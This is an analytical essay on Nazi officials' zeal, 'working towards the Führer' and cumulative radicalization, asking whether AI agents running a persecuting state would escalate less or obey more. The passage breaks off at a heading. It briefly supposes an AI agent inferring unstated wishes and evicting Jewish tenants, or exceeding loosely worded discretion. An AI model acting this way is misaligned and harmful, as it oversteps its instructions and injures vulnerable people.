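# Officials' Zeal and Cumulative Radicalization, and Whether AI Agents Would Lack Them

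## The question, and the history needed to understand it

Many officials in Nazi Germany did more against the Jews than their orders required. Historians use two concepts to describe this. The British historian Ian Kershaw introduced "working towards the Führer", which means acting without orders on what one thinks the leader wants. The German historian Hans Mommsen used "cumulative radicalization" for the process in which rival agencies and emergencies of their own making drove policy to ever more extreme measures. On both accounts, officials as well as Hitler made the persecution worse.

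Suppose a state determined to persecute a minority gave its officials' work to AI agents. It would lose the eager officials, who did more than they were ordered to, but also those who stalled or refused. Would losing the eager officials reduce the persecution more than losing the reluctant ones would increase it?

The Nazi state employed both zealous people and people who merely complied. In *The Development of Holocaust Research*, Browning (2026) recalls his study of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of older conscripts who shot Jews in occupied Poland and forced others onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. Some of the men killed eagerly, some merely complied, and some evaded the task.

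In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and making choices along the way. An agent told to compile a register of property would search the files, write to other offices and decide what to do about doubtful entries. A chatbot that answers a single question is not an agent in this sense. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf an official or AI agent acts, such as a minister or a police headquarters. Refusal means that an official or AI agent declines to carry out an order or request.

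### From exclusion to mass murder, 1933 to 1942

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Over the next six years, German authorities issued more than 400 decrees and regulations against Jews, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Antisemitic Legislation 1933–1939*. The ministries wrote the national laws. According to German History in Documents and Images, the Interior Ministry under Wilhelm Frick issued the law of 7 April 1933 that expelled Jews and political opponents from the civil service. Meanwhile, the SA, the Nazi Party's stormtroopers, harassed and attacked Jews in the streets. The Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 excluded Jews from citizenship and forbade them to marry non-Jewish Germans.

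State, regional and municipal officials issued many decrees against Jews "acting on their own initiatives", in the museum's words. Berlin's commissioner for health suspended Jewish doctors from the city's welfare services on 31 March 1933, a week before the civil service law. The mayor of Munich forbade Jewish doctors to treat non-Jewish patients, and the Bavarian interior ministry closed medical schools to Jewish students. By 1939 the restrictions covered carrier pigeons and lottery tickets, and it was the president of the German Lottery who imposed the ban on tickets.

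The regime excluded Jews and then expropriated them. In April 1938 the government ordered Jews to report all property worth more than 5,000 Reichsmarks, and in November it closed every Jewish-owned business. By the spring of 1939 most of these firms had passed to non-Jewish Germans, at prices that officials fixed well below market value. Mommsen (1997) said in an interview that after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, about 8,000 shops and small enterprises in Vienna went to party members considered deserving.

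All this was meant to make Jews leave. Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS (the party's elite corps) and the police, pressed for emigration, as did his deputy Reinhard Heydrich. The Gauleiter, the party's regional leaders, had aims of their own. The party had 32 regions in the summer of 1933, and the German Propaganda Archive describes the Gauleiter's rule in them as almost absolute. The Gauleiter were involved in the pogrom of 9 and 10 November 1938. According to the Nuremberg judgment, as transcribed by the history website PHDN, the secret police (Gestapo) and the SS security service had instructions to coordinate the pogrom's measures with the Gauleiter and the district leaders below them.

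In September 1939 Germany invaded Poland and brought far more Jews under its rule. German authorities there forced them into ghettos, at first as a stopgap while the leadership considered where to send them. Until mid-1941 Nazi leaders looked for what they called a "territorial solution". Longerich explains in *Hitler's Role in the Persecution of the Jews by the Nazi Regime* that this meant deporting Jews to some territory at the edge of the empire where they would not have enough to live on and would perish.

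Some Gauleiter moved faster. On 22 October 1940 the Gauleiter Wagner and Josef Bürckel deported the Jews of south-western Germany to southern France, in two separate operations timed to coincide. Adolf Eichmann, who ran the Gestapo's office for Jewish affairs, described Wagner as a Gauleiter gone wild who wanted to be rid of his Jews in no time, a remark that gave Hiller, in *Da war irgendwo ein wildgewordener Gauleiter in Baden*, a title. (Eichmann had good reason to push responsibility onto others, so his word alone proves little about who started it.)

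Systematic killing began after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Mobile SS and police units, including the Einsatzgruppen, at first shot mainly Jewish men of military age, but by August they were murdering whole communities. The army supplied logistics and men, and some army units carried out massacres themselves. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum gives different estimates of how many people were killed in these shootings and in gas vans. Its *Final Solution* gives 1.0 to 1.5 million for the occupied Soviet Union, while its *Introduction to the Holocaust* gives as many as 2 million for all territory that Germany seized from Soviet forces. The two estimates may not cover the same area.

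The SS meanwhile accumulated authority. On 17 July 1941 Hitler made Himmler responsible for security in the occupied Soviet Union, and two weeks later Hermann Göring, acting as Hitler's second-in-command, authorized Heydrich to prepare a "complete solution of the Jewish question". In October Himmler authorized Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police leader in the Lublin district, to murder the Jews of the Generalgouvernement, the part of Poland that Germany occupied but did not annex. Globocnik's staff set up killing centres at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. The regional authorities in the Warthegau, a Polish region that Germany had annexed, built another at Chełmno, and Auschwitz-Birkenau began operating as a killing centre in the spring of 1942. The regime and its helpers murdered six million Jews, nearly 2.7 million of them at these five centres.

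The ministries were still involved. On 20 January 1942 Heydrich called fifteen senior officials to a villa at Wannsee, outside the centre of Berlin. They included men from the ministries of justice and the interior, the Foreign Office and the party chancellery. Nobody objected to the policy of murder, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Wannsee Conference and the "Final Solution"*. The objections participants did raise followed the interests of their offices. The genocide was already under way, and the conference did not decide on it. According to the House of the Wannsee Conference's *The Meeting on January 20, 1942*, the meeting confirmed that the SS had won the previous year's dispute over who was in charge.

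### Many agencies under one leader

The usual name for a state in which such disputes keep arising is polycracy, or rule by several competing agencies with overlapping powers under one leader. *Polykratie* (Hachtmann 2018) traces the idea to the political scientist Franz Neumann, who in 1942 described Nazi Germany as four blocs: the party, the army, industry and the ministerial bureaucracy. Each bloc made its own rules, ran its own administration and judged its own cases, and the blocs settled matters among themselves by informal bargains. Peter Hüttenberger turned this into a theory in 1976. He argued that no constitution accepted by everyone fixed the agencies' powers, that each agency's position depended on its strength relative to the others, and that no stable balance ever formed.

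The regular institutions of government also played a smaller role. The cabinet met less and less often, and ministers circulated drafts in writing instead. Hitler appointed special commissioners, beginning with an inspector-general for roads in July 1933, who answered directly to him and encroached on the ministries' responsibilities. Göring's appointment in 1936 to run the Four-Year Plan, the economic programme, greatly accelerated this trend.

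Anti-Jewish policy in 1938 is an example of polycracy. Regional party organizations wanted Jewish property because the party treasurer kept them short of money. Göring wanted foreign currency to pay for raw material imports. Himmler and Heydrich wanted Jews to emigrate. Mommsen points out that these men had no forum in which to debate the matter, and that each could cite some order of Hitler's to support his own policy.

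The historian Michael Burleigh has objected that overlapping agencies and turf wars are a feature of modern industrial societies, and so explain nothing particular about Nazi Germany. He has a point, since the democratic Weimar Republic, which preceded Hitler, also had turf wars and overlapping agencies, including special commissioners. Hachtmann answers that the Nazi state splintered to an unprecedented degree, and that Weimar's commissioners mostly had fairly precise tasks and a time limit. The splintering also did not make the state weak. *Multi-Level Governance in Hitler's Germany* (2017) argues that improvised arrangements between old administrations, party bodies and new special agencies produced workable forms of rule and helped the leadership mobilize the country for war.

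### Intentionalists and functionalists

Historians argued for two decades over how much all this mattered compared with what Hitler himself wanted. At a conference in 1979 the British historian Tim Mason named the two sides. Intentionalists trace the Holocaust mainly to Hitler's long-held aims, while functionalists trace it mainly to how the regime worked. Lucy Dawidowicz, the most emphatic intentionalist, argued that Hitler had conceived of killing the Jews by 1918 or 1919 and then waited for his opportunities. Martin Broszat, a functionalist, argued that there had never been one comprehensive decision. In his account, local killings in late 1941 and early 1942, each improvised as a way out of a blocked deportation plan, grew together into a programme. Mommsen, also a functionalist, called Hitler a "weak dictator".

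The documents allow both readings, partly because Hitler avoided giving written orders about the murder and words such as "removal" and "final solution" changed meaning as policy changed. Even in the 1980s, few scholars held either extreme position. *Implementing the Final Solution* (1988) observes that Kershaw, Mommsen and Browning all saw the danger of reducing the debate to two positions, though all three were closer to the functionalist one.

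In 1997 Mommsen said that "the conflict between the functionalists and the intentionalists is vanishing" and that he was ready to accept many intentionalist arguments. According to Browning, most historians came to agree in the 1990s that the decision was made in a series of steps, the decisive ones in 1941 and early 1942, rather than at a single moment. They also agreed that the centre in Berlin and the men on the periphery radicalized each other, and that cooperation among the agencies mattered more than their rivalries. This last finding is hard to reconcile with the older functionalist view that infighting drove escalation.

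The remaining dispute is about degree. Regional studies stress local initiative, while Longerich and Browning give more weight to Hitler and Himmler. Globocnik's killing programme shows why the dispute is hard to settle. According to Mommsen, Globocnik took the initiative and the central agencies in Berlin then joined in, while the museum's account starts with Himmler's authorization. Both can be true, since a subordinate may press for permission that his superior is glad to give, but it is hard to say how much of the result to attribute to each man.

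The question about AI depends partly on how much of the escalation came from below rather than from the top. The larger that share, the more escalation might have been prevented by replacing eager officials with something less eager. The agreement of the 1990s rules out both extremes but leaves a wide range between them.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting AI agents to slow such a process starts from Kershaw's account of how the regime moved. Hitler's personal style of rule, in a passage quoted by the University of Oregon, "invited radical initiatives from below" and offered them backing so long as they fitted his broad aims. Anticipating his will was the way to get ahead. An initiative from below, in this sense, is a measure that a subordinate proposes or carries out beyond what orders required. Take away the people who wanted to get ahead, or who believed in the cause,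 and the initiatives should dry up. Spelled out, with the cost added as a fifth premise, the argument runs:

1. Initiative from below made the persecution much worse than orders from above would have made it.
2. That initiative came from ideology, ambition or rivalry.
3. AI agents doing the same work would lack ideology, ambition and rivalry.
4. Lacking them, AI agents would not take such initiative, either alone or in groups.
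5. The same replacement would remove refusal, because the officials who might have declined an order would no longer be there to decline it.

Premises 1 to 4 together suggest less escalation. Premise 5 suggests more harm, because orders that some officials would have evaded or obstructed would now be carried out. The premises don't establish which effect is larger, so even someone who accepts all five can't yet tell what the net effect would be.

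Some of the five premises are open to doubt. Premise 2 may omit some motives, since Browning's explanation of the police battalion relies heavily on conformity and peer pressure, which are neither ideology nor ambition. Rivalry is a doubtful item in premise 3 because it may come from the organization more than from the individual official. Göring's organization needed foreign currency in 1938 regardless of who staffed it, and an AI agent working for such an organization would be assigned to meet that need. Premise 4 is an inference from motives to conduct, which fails if an AI agent can exceed its instructions for reasons unrelated to hatred or a career.

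Premise 5 assumes that AI agents would obey where some humans would not. It also assumes that humans did refuse, so that replacing them would remove that refusal. The historical record on this varies by place and rank. Some of the policemen in Battalion 101 evaded the shooting, while none of the fifteen officials at Wannsee spoke against the policy.

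## "Working towards the Führer": acting on a leader's presumed wishes

Kershaw's explanation for why officials took steps in the persecution that nobody had ordered came from a routine speech that a Nazi official gave in 1934. As Kershaw recalls in *Hitler, the Nazi Regime, and German Society*, he was planning a history of German society under the Nazis at the end of the 1980s and found that he could not describe how Germans behaved without first explaining how the regime worked. Neither the extreme intentionalist nor the extreme functionalist picture of Hitler satisfied him.

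In *Working Towards the Führer* (1993), Kershaw asked why the Nazi regime kept growing more extreme instead of stabilizing. He began by comparing Hitler with Stalin.

### Hitler's way of ruling

Stalin chaired all the important committees and sent out a stream of letters and directives. Hitler chaired no formal committee after the first years of his rule and wrote almost nothing down. The only major policy document he wrote between 1933 and 1945 was a 1936 memorandum on the Four-Year Plan, and at the time he gave copies to just two people, neither of them the economics minister.

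Hitler's directives to the civil administration were sporadic, oral and often cryptic. They usually reached the ministries through Hans Lammers, the head of the Reich Chancellery, but even he had trouble seeing Hitler. In October 1938 Lammers wrote to Hitler's adjutant begging for an appointment, because urgent business had been piling up for almost seven weeks. Fritz Wiedemann, a former adjutant, recalled after the war that Hitler disliked studying documents, sometimes decided important matters without asking for the files, and believed that many things sorted themselves out if left alone.

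A leader like this gives his officials too few instructions. That would explain disorder but not radicalization, since officials might respond by doing nothing or carrying on as before. Kershaw still had to explain why so many of them pushed in the same direction.

### Charismatic authority and its three functions

He found it in the work of the sociologist Max Weber. Under legal-rational authority, people obey whoever holds an office, within impersonal rules. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they see greatness in him and believe he has a heroic mission. Charismatic authority tends to arise in a crisis. It is unstable because the leader can lose it by disappointing his followers, or it can fade as his rule becomes routine.

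Kershaw argues that in Germany charismatic authority was added on top of the existing bureaucracy rather than replacing it. Civil servants went on doing their jobs, while lawyers began to treat Hitler's will as the source of law. Charismatic authority also gave Hitler a reason, beyond personal habit, to stay remote. A leader whose followers think him infallible risks his standing whenever he takes sides in a quarrel, so Hitler tended to wait until someone had won.

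His mission was national rebirth through racial purity and a racial empire. It was vague, and nobody could say when it would be complete. Kershaw gives the leader who embodied it three functions:

- As unifier, Hitler held together the party's warring factions and also conservatives in the army, business and the civil service, who could each read their own hopes into so vague an idea.
- As activator, he stimulated people to act. Party members had pent-up energies, and many doctors, lawyers and teachers had ambitions that they thought the Weimar Republic had frustrated.
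- As enabler, he gave implicit backing to anyone whose actions served his broad aims, however inhumane the actions were.

Kershaw thinks the last function was perhaps the most important. One of his examples is sterilization. Weeks before Hitler took power, the German Doctors' Association was proposing a law that would have allowed only voluntary sterilization. The law of July 1933 allowed compulsory sterilization. Hitler authorized the "euthanasia" programme, the killing of mentally ill and disabled people, in a few lines typed on his private notepaper. He expressly ruled out a law or decree. The programme had killed more than 70,000 people by mid-1941.

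A leader acting as an activator can only move officials who want something that the mission promises, so an AI agent with no longing for national rebirth may well not respond. Acting as an enabler requires much less, because the subordinate, human or not, only has to take the leader's known aims as permission.

### What Willikens said

On 21 February 1934, Werner Willikens, state secretary in the Ministry of Food, said that Hitler "can hardly dictate from above everything which he intends to realise". This is true of anyone who runs a large organization, but Willikens also assumed that Hitler's intentions already existed and that a subordinate only had to work out what they were. An official who thinks this way sees himself as carrying out an order that has not arrived yet, rather than making policy.

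Willikens went on to complain of people who had "simply waited for orders and instructions". Everybody, he said, had a duty to try to work towards the Führer along the lines Hitler would wish. Officials in an ordinary bureaucracy are right to wait for instructions, but Willikens treated waiting as a failing. He added that it had happened very often and would unfortunately continue. The speech that gave the concept its name is therefore also evidence that many officials were not working towards the Führer in early 1934.

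"Anyone who makes mistakes will notice it soon enough," he continued, meaning that correction would come after the act. By mistakes he meant misjudging what Hitler wanted. He did not mention harm to anyone else or name a penalty.

Officials who correctly judged what Hitler wanted were promised that they would one day have the finest reward, "the sudden legal confirmation" of their work. They would act first, and the law would later authorize what they had done. Berlin's commissioner for health did something similar when he suspended Jewish doctors a week before the civil service law appeared, though he may have heard that the law was coming. The promise suited Hitler's working habits. According to the London Review of Books' *Hopping in His Matchbox*, he often watched a subordinate develop a policy and then adopted it as his own "irrevocable decision".

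These remarks set up a lopsided incentive. An official who guesses right can expect a reward, one who goes too far will "notice", and one who waits has neglected his duty. Where everyone knows that the leader wants harsher treatment of some group, an official therefore has more to gain from going too far than from holding back. Willikens did not call for cruelty in these remarks, and his own field was agriculture.

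Willikens was urging officials to act this way, so his speech alone is weak evidence that they did. Kershaw himself writes only that the comments "hint at" how charismatic authority functioned.

### The literal and the indirect sense

Kershaw uses the phrase in two senses. In the literal sense, it describes party functionaries and SS men who set out to do what they thought Hitler wanted. They often benefited, since the work brought the SS power, prestige and money. Kershaw's example is Eichmann, who rose from a menial post to manage the "Final Solution" (historians disagree about his motives).

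In the indirect sense of the phrase, people helped to bring about Hitler's aims although ideology was "secondary, or perhaps even absent altogether". Civil servants wanted promotion, small businessmen cast doubt on competitors' "Aryan" descent to ruin them, and people denounced their neighbours to the Gestapo to settle scores. Kershaw also includes industrialists who wanted foreign slave labour, generals who were not Nazis but wanted a modern army, and conservatives who disliked the Nazis but feared the Bolsheviks more.

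The list also includes doctors who hurried to nominate asylum patients for the "euthanasia" programme. Some of them wanted a eugenically "healthier" people, an ideological aim that overlapped with Hitler's. The businessman is the clearer case because he needed no beliefs about race.

For agents without an ideology, the indirect sense matters most. The businessman shows that a person indifferent to racial doctrine could still advance it if the regime's aims offered him a way to get something he wanted. An AI agent would at least have its assigned task as a goal. Suppose a city housing office tells an agent to shorten its waiting list, and the office's past decisions show that it approves whatever drives Jews out. The agent could work out, without hating anyone, that evicting Jewish tenants would free up flats. Whether real AI agents infer their users' wishes in this way is an empirical question.

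The denouncers and business rivals mostly weren't acting as officials, so they would keep sending their letters even if a state replaced its officials with AI agents.

### Arthur Greiser in the Warthegau

Arthur Greiser was the Gauleiter of the Warthegau, the annexed Polish region where the Chełmno killing centre stood. Hitler said he asked only that his Gauleiter in the East be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. He left the method to them. Greiser and his arch-rival Albert Forster, the Gauleiter of West Prussia, each wanted to be the first to report success. Kershaw calls the result a "competition in brutality", and adds that this was allegedly the opposite of what Hitler wanted. If so, subordinates who compete to please a leader can go further than he wishes.

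According to Kershaw's *Improvised Genocide?* (1992), Nazi leaders in the Warthegau were the first to explicitly raise the possibility of killing the Jews in the ghettos, in the summer of 1941. The killing at Chełmno began in early December. A document listed in the Institut für Zeitgeschichte's *VEJ10 Dokumentenverzeichnis* records that on 5 December officials at a meeting in Łódź, the site of the region's biggest ghetto, learned that Greiser had ordered the murder of the sick there.

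Greiser also asked Himmler for permission to kill about 100,000 Jews, and Himmler granted it. The exact date is unclear, but it was well before 1 May 1942, when Greiser wrote to Himmler that the operation, "approved by you" in agreement with Heydrich, could be finished within two or three months. Kłodzinski's *Attempts to exterminate the Polish people under the pretext of fighting tuberculosis* reproduces the letter. The initiative came from below, but Greiser did not act on his own authority.

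In the same letter Greiser also proposed killing about 35,000 Poles in his region who had open, infectious tuberculosis, on condition that a public health officer had certified each of them as incurable. He wrote that about 230,000 Poles there had tuberculosis and that those with the open form were a danger to German settlers. He admitted that such a measure was impossible in Germany proper, but he thought he could take responsibility for it in the Warthegau. He already had an "efficient" special unit that would soon finish killing the Jews, and he wanted to begin preparing its next task before then.

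At first nobody objected. Wilhelm Koppe, the SS and police leader in the region, wrote two days later to support the plan. Himmler's assistant Rudolf Brandt asked the Security Police for an opinion on it and told Koppe that Hitler would make the final decision, according to the judgment of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. The Security Police replied on 9 June that it had "no scruples" and asked only that the killings attract as little attention as possible. Himmler consented in principle on 27 June.

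In November, Kurt Blome, the deputy to the Reich's public health leader, raised objections. Greiser had named him in May as someone who appreciated the danger. Blome wrote that they could kill the seriously ill, isolate them strictly, or create a reservation for all the tuberculosis patients. He conceded that killing was the simplest option, but warned that it could not be kept secret and that Germany's enemies would use it as propaganda, especially among Catholic Italians and doctors around the world. He also recalled that Hitler had halted the programme in the asylums, and advised Greiser to make sure Hitler would really agree.

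Greiser forwarded this letter to Himmler. In a passage that prosecutors later quoted to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, he complained that Blome was raising objections only after months of joint preparation. He wrote that he did not believe Hitler "needs to be asked again in this matter". At their last discussion, he said, Hitler had told him that he could deal with the Jews according to his own judgement. By Greiser's own account, then, he was applying the discretion Hitler had given him over the Jews to a different group. On 3 December Himmler dropped the plan because of Blome's misgivings and suggested that Greiser find an area to which the incurable could be sent.

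Nobody knows when Greiser had the conversation with Hitler that he gave as his reason for not asking again. Kershaw weighs several possibilities in *Improvised Genocide?* and thinks it most likely that the conversation took place much earlier and that Greiser brought it up in the autumn of 1942 to help him in the dispute over tuberculosis. If so, Greiser was using Hitler's wishes as an argument against a colleague, whether or not they also motivated him.

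Blome may also have been guessing at Hitler's wishes, but in order to prevent killings. In trial testimony published by Harvard Law School, he said that this was why he had written his letter, and that he had sent a copy to Martin Bormann, Hitler's gatekeeper, so that the misgivings would reach Hitler and the decision would not lie mainly with Himmler. He had good reason to say this as a defendant, but the Nuernberg Military Tribunal found that his explanation raised a reasonable doubt, because Blome knew that moral objections would make little impression on Hitler or Himmler. If he was telling the truth, his guess at what Hitler would dislike saved up to 35,000 people from the special unit.

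### Obedience, fear and discretion

An official works towards the leader when he acts on the leader's presumed wishes without being ordered to. The mayor of Munich did this when, on his own initiative, he forbade Jewish doctors to treat non-Jewish patients. Carrying out an order does not count, even if the order is monstrous and the official carries it out gladly. Officials who registered Jewish property in 1938 because a decree required it, for example, were obeying.

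An official may also go beyond his orders because he is afraid of looking lax. Australian Book Review's *Hitler*, a review of Longerich's biography, describes the regime as resting on fear and surveillance. Frightened officials and hopeful ones can be hard to tell apart, but a frightened official can stop once he has done enough to protect himself, whereas one who hopes for a reward has reason to keep going and to act before others do. Greiser's letter of 1 May does not read like the work of a frightened man, since he offered to take responsibility for something nobody had asked him to do.

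Discretion is harder to separate from working towards the leader. Many rules leave a decision to the official, as when officials fixed the prices at which Jewish owners had to sell their firms. Setting a low price within the permitted range was harsh, but it was the official's job. An official works towards the leader when no rule gives him the decision and he relies on what the leader would presumably want. Greiser moved from discretion to presumed wishes when he turned from the Jews to the Poles. For the Jews he claimed a discretion that Hitler had granted him, while for the Poles he had only an analogy. An AI agent working from a loosely worded instruction could exceed its discretion just as easily, because the instruction wouldn't specify where that discretion ended.

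### Does the concept explain too much?

In its indirect sense, the concept is very broad. Kershaw writes that careerists and denouncers were "in a way" working towards the Führer, and that people furthered Nazi aims "intentionally or unwittingly". If acting unwittingly counts, almost any German who was not resisting qualifies. A concept that fits both Greiser and a man with a grudge against his neighbour does little to explain why either of them acted.

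This criticism of the widest version seems right, though Kershaw does call the phrase a metaphor. It doesn't rule out a narrower version, in which a person acts without orders, based on what he thinks the leader wants, and expects approval afterwards. A historian can test that in a particular case by looking for an order, or for signs that the person gave no thought to Hitler's wishes. The narrower version excludes the man with the grudge, though his is one of the cases most relevant to agents without an ideology. His case is better treated as evidence about the regime, which acted on whatever served its aims, regardless of why people had supplied it.

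Even the narrow version has a problem with evidence, because Hitler gave many of his instructions orally. An official who followed an unrecorded order can look exactly like one who took the initiative, so the more such orders Hitler gave, the more the concept will overstate how much officials did on their own.

Longerich thinks that Kershaw did underestimate Hitler. In a review of Kershaw's two-volume biography, Longerich, in *Working Towards the Führer* (2002), calls it a landmark but objects that it stresses Hitler's symbolic role more than his personal part in decisions. Hitler accumulated enormous power after 1936. Longerich suggests that this may have freed him from the dependence on followers that charismatic leadership implies. In his expert report for the libel case that the Holocaust denier David Irving brought against Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Longerich traces to Hitler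 both the measures that followed the November 1938 pogrom and the order to begin deporting Jews from Germany. His later biography goes further. Its Hitler is the principal agent, and the others "jump to his unpredictable tune", as Overy puts it in *The Great Dictator?*

Kershaw and Longerich agree more than this suggests. Kershaw also rejects Mommsen's view of Hitler as a "weak dictator", as First Things' *Hitler 1936–1945* points out. In a footnote to the 1993 essay, he accepts the historian Dieter Rebentisch's finding that Hitler intervened in civilian affairs far more than scholars once thought, but adds that a few favoured leaders with regular access to Hitler usually prompted these interventions. Kershaw holds that Goebbels instigated the pogrom and Hitler expressly approved it, which is compatible with Longerich's view that Hitler ordered what came next. The two differ mainly over how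 much weight to give others' prompting relative to Hitler's approval.

The Warthegau offers evidence of both local initiative and orders from above. *The Origins of Operation Reinhard* dates the decision to murder the region's Jews to around the end of September or the beginning of October 1941, before Hitler's decision about the Jews of Europe as a whole, which suggests that the region acted before Berlin did. But in September Himmler had written to Greiser with Hitler's order to deport Jews from Germany, and the first of them arrived in the Warthegau that autumn. In *Improvised Genocide?* Kershaw himself agrees that this order amounted to a decision to kill the Jews of Europe. A less eager governor than Greiser might never have asked Himmler for permission to kill 100,000 people, but he would still have had trains of deported Jews arriving from Germany and Hitler's instruction to make the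 territory completely German.

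## Cumulative radicalization: how rival initiatives made policy more extreme

Officials outside the region Greiser governed were also acting on what they took to be Hitler's wishes. They often wanted incompatible things, yet the measures they produced kept getting harsher and rarely became milder. Mommsen named this process "cumulative radicalization" in 1976.

Kershaw's concept describes how a person behaves, while Mommsen's describes what happens when many such people work in the same badly organized state. Either can occur without the other. In a state with a working cabinet, ministers might read an eager official's proposal, decide it was mad and shelve it. A Gauleiter who seized Jewish shops because the party treasurer kept him short of money could help to radicalize policy without considering what Hitler wanted.

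### How the process works

Mommsen described the mechanism in his 1997 interview. Laid out as a loop, it runs roughly like this:

1. Several agencies have a claim to the same field, because nobody has fixed the limits of their powers.
2. Their chiefs compete for it. Only Hitler can settle the matter, so they compete for his favour too.
3. One of them takes a radical measure, such as expelling people or seizing their property.
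4. The measure causes a new problem, which officials treat as an emergency.
5. Somebody proposes a more radical remedy.
6. No cabinet or party council meets at which anyone could object, so the remedy goes ahead, and the rivals compete from there.

The loop also produces new rivals. Mommsen (1997), in *Cumulative radicalisation and progressive self-destruction as structural determinants of the Nazi dictatorship*, describes how the regime kept founding special agencies. These made the regime more efficient in the short term but further fragmented the administration, and Mommsen thinks the regime was destroying its own ability to govern.

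These six steps don't explain why the measures became harsher, since the rivals could have competed on cost or popularity instead. Mommsen gives two reasons why they competed in harshness. Hitler always shielded radical antisemites from legal punishment, even when they had committed crimes, so they risked little by going too far. The party had also lost almost all its influence over other fields of policy, where vested interests blocked it, but no such interests protected the Jews. Activists who resented their exclusion from government therefore turned against the Jews, and civil administrators steered them that way to keep them occupied.

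Both reasons depend on antisemitism. Hitler protected the radicals because he shared their aims, and Mommsen himself calls him the "ideological engine" of the persecution. The regime's structure can explain why policy kept moving, but not its direction, which can't be explained without hatred of the Jews, at least at the top. If a leader sets the direction of policy, the state may not need officials who share his aims.

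The lack of any forum also shaped how people could object. In 1942 Hans Frank, who governed the Generalgouvernement, protested to Hitler that Himmler was taking Jewish workers out of the armaments factories. Hitler told him to settle it with Himmler. *Anatomie des SS-Staates* (Buchheim, Broszat and colleagues, 1967) describes saying "yes, but" as the only kind of opposition that stood much chance. The objector endorsed the aim but raised concerns about the means, as Blome did over the tuberculosis patients.

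A public health doctor in Warsaw was less careful. In December 1942 he wrote to Hitler opposing a proposal he had heard at an official meeting, to kill 70,000 elderly people and young children during the resettlement of 200,000 Poles. He first warned of enemy propaganda, but went on to argue that Germany had no interest in reducing the Polish population and that killing Polish children would destroy any remaining willingness to come to terms. Himmler intended to put him in a concentration camp for the rest of the war, but gave up the idea after the head of the health service interceded.

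### The pogrom of November 1938

Mommsen uses the loop to explain the pogrom. The party, Göring and the SS were already pursuing competing aims, and the plunder of Vienna that spring had made the party more eager for Jewish property. Julius Streicher, the Gauleiter of Franconia, tried to take over Jewish property to raise money for his region, and the economics minister Hjalmar Schacht, who might have got in the way, had lost his post.

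The Gestapo then created a crisis by trying to get rid of Polish Jews living in Germany before Poland could disown them. It drove 16,000 of them to the border, but Polish border officials refused to cooperate and the operation failed. On 7 November Herschel Grynszpan, a young Polish Jew whose family had been driven out, shot the German diplomat Ernst vom Rath in Paris. The pogrom began two days later.

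Mommsen argues that the failed expulsion had damaged the regime's prestige, that this loss had to be made up for, and that its leaders therefore overreacted to the shooting. This is a guess about their state of mind. The link through Grynszpan's family is firmer, since the expulsion led to the shooting and the shooting gave the Nazi leaders their pretext.

If the emergency was only a pretext, though, that is a problem for the theory, because the emergency then excused the escalation more than it caused it. Mommsen himself observed, according to a Yad Vashem memorial essay, that the Nazis liked to present what they wanted to do anyway as retaliation. They called the 1933 boycott of Jewish shops an answer to foreign "atrocity propaganda", and the Nuremberg Laws an answer to an American judge who had released some people who removed a swastika flag from a German ship in New York.

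The rivals got less out of the pogrom than they had hoped. The party made no profit. Heydrich wanted ghettos and a compulsory yellow star, but Hitler approved neither. Göring did put Heydrich in charge of the "Jewish question", and the regime once again strictly prohibited illegal attacks by party radicals. The rivals could all agree on excluding Jews from the economy completely. The persecution became worse even though none of them had clearly won, because they compromised at the expense of the Jews.

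### Resettlement and the ghettos

From the autumn of 1939 the regime brought ethnic Germans from the Baltic states and Volhynia, and later from Bessarabia, to settle in the parts of Poland it had annexed. To provide them with farms and houses, the SS planned to expel the Poles and Jews who lived there. The German historian Götz Aly argued that this programme helped push the regime towards murder. Mommsen agrees and calls the programme an "indispensable impetus". By his estimate, Eichmann and Globocnik at first spent about 80 percent of their time on resettlement and only 10 percent on the "Jewish question". When resettlement failed almost completely, killing Jews became a substitute for it, the one part of a huge plan for the East that they could still carry out.

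Browning (2004), in *The Origins of the Final Solution*, traces Nazi leaders' plans from September 1939 onwards to expel the Jews, first to a reservation near Lublin, then to Madagascar, and then somewhere further east. In this case, rivalry between agencies slowed the Lublin plan, since Göring and Frank both opposed it, and by March 1940 Hitler had lost his enthusiasm. But the blocked deportations left Polish Jews in overcrowded ghettos, where hunger and disease produced the next emergency.

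German officials in Poland disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Some wanted to let the Jews starve, while others wanted to put them to work, which would cover the cost of their food, reduce the risk of epidemics and help the war economy. In Browning's account, almost none of these officials expected Jews to be living in Poland in the long run. German policy had created conditions that city administrators short of housing, doctors facing epidemics and policemen fighting the black market could all agree were untenable.

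Browning describes two vicious circles. In the first, the leaders wanted no Jews under their rule, but every conquest added more. In the second, each anti-Jewish measure left the Jews poorer and sicker, and the German occupiers who saw them that way thought of them as less human and asked for harsher ones.

Sending more food could have solved a ghetto's food shortage, but the officials who complained of impossible conditions took for granted that this was ruled out, whatever they personally felt about Jews. An AI agent told to stop an epidemic in a ghetto, with no power to enlarge the ghetto or raise the rations, would start from the same limit.

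### Globocnik in Lublin

Globocnik is Mommsen's outstanding example of initiative from below during the war. After Globocnik acted, the central agencies in Berlin sent Eichmann to Lublin to study the killing facilities. At Wannsee, Heydrich referred to Globocnik's use of Jewish labour to build a road.

But even Mommsen did not think Globocnik started the escalation. According to the Yad Vashem essay, Mommsen saw the "murder by labour" programme, which Globocnik ran with another SS leader, Katzmann, as one step among several. He connected it with an earlier step, Hitler and Himmler's decision on 17 September 1941 to begin deporting Jews from Germany.

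Browning's account of Belzec, one of Globocnik's killing centres, shows how much Globocnik depended on Berlin. Polish workmen began building it on 1 November 1941 under SS supervision. The men who were to run it came from the "euthanasia" programme, and their commander, Christian Wirth, apparently did not regard Globocnik as his superior. In February 1942 they tested the gas chambers by murdering the 150 Jewish labourers who had worked on the camp. Wirth then took his team back to Berlin without asking Globocnik, who learned of it from a telephone call.

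They returned in early March, after negotiations in Berlin had presumably settled who gave orders to whom. Himmler met Globocnik in mid-March, and the first trains arrived within days. Globocnik may well have pressed for the camp, but he could not open it until Berlin sent him the staff.

### Does the concept excuse the perpetrators?

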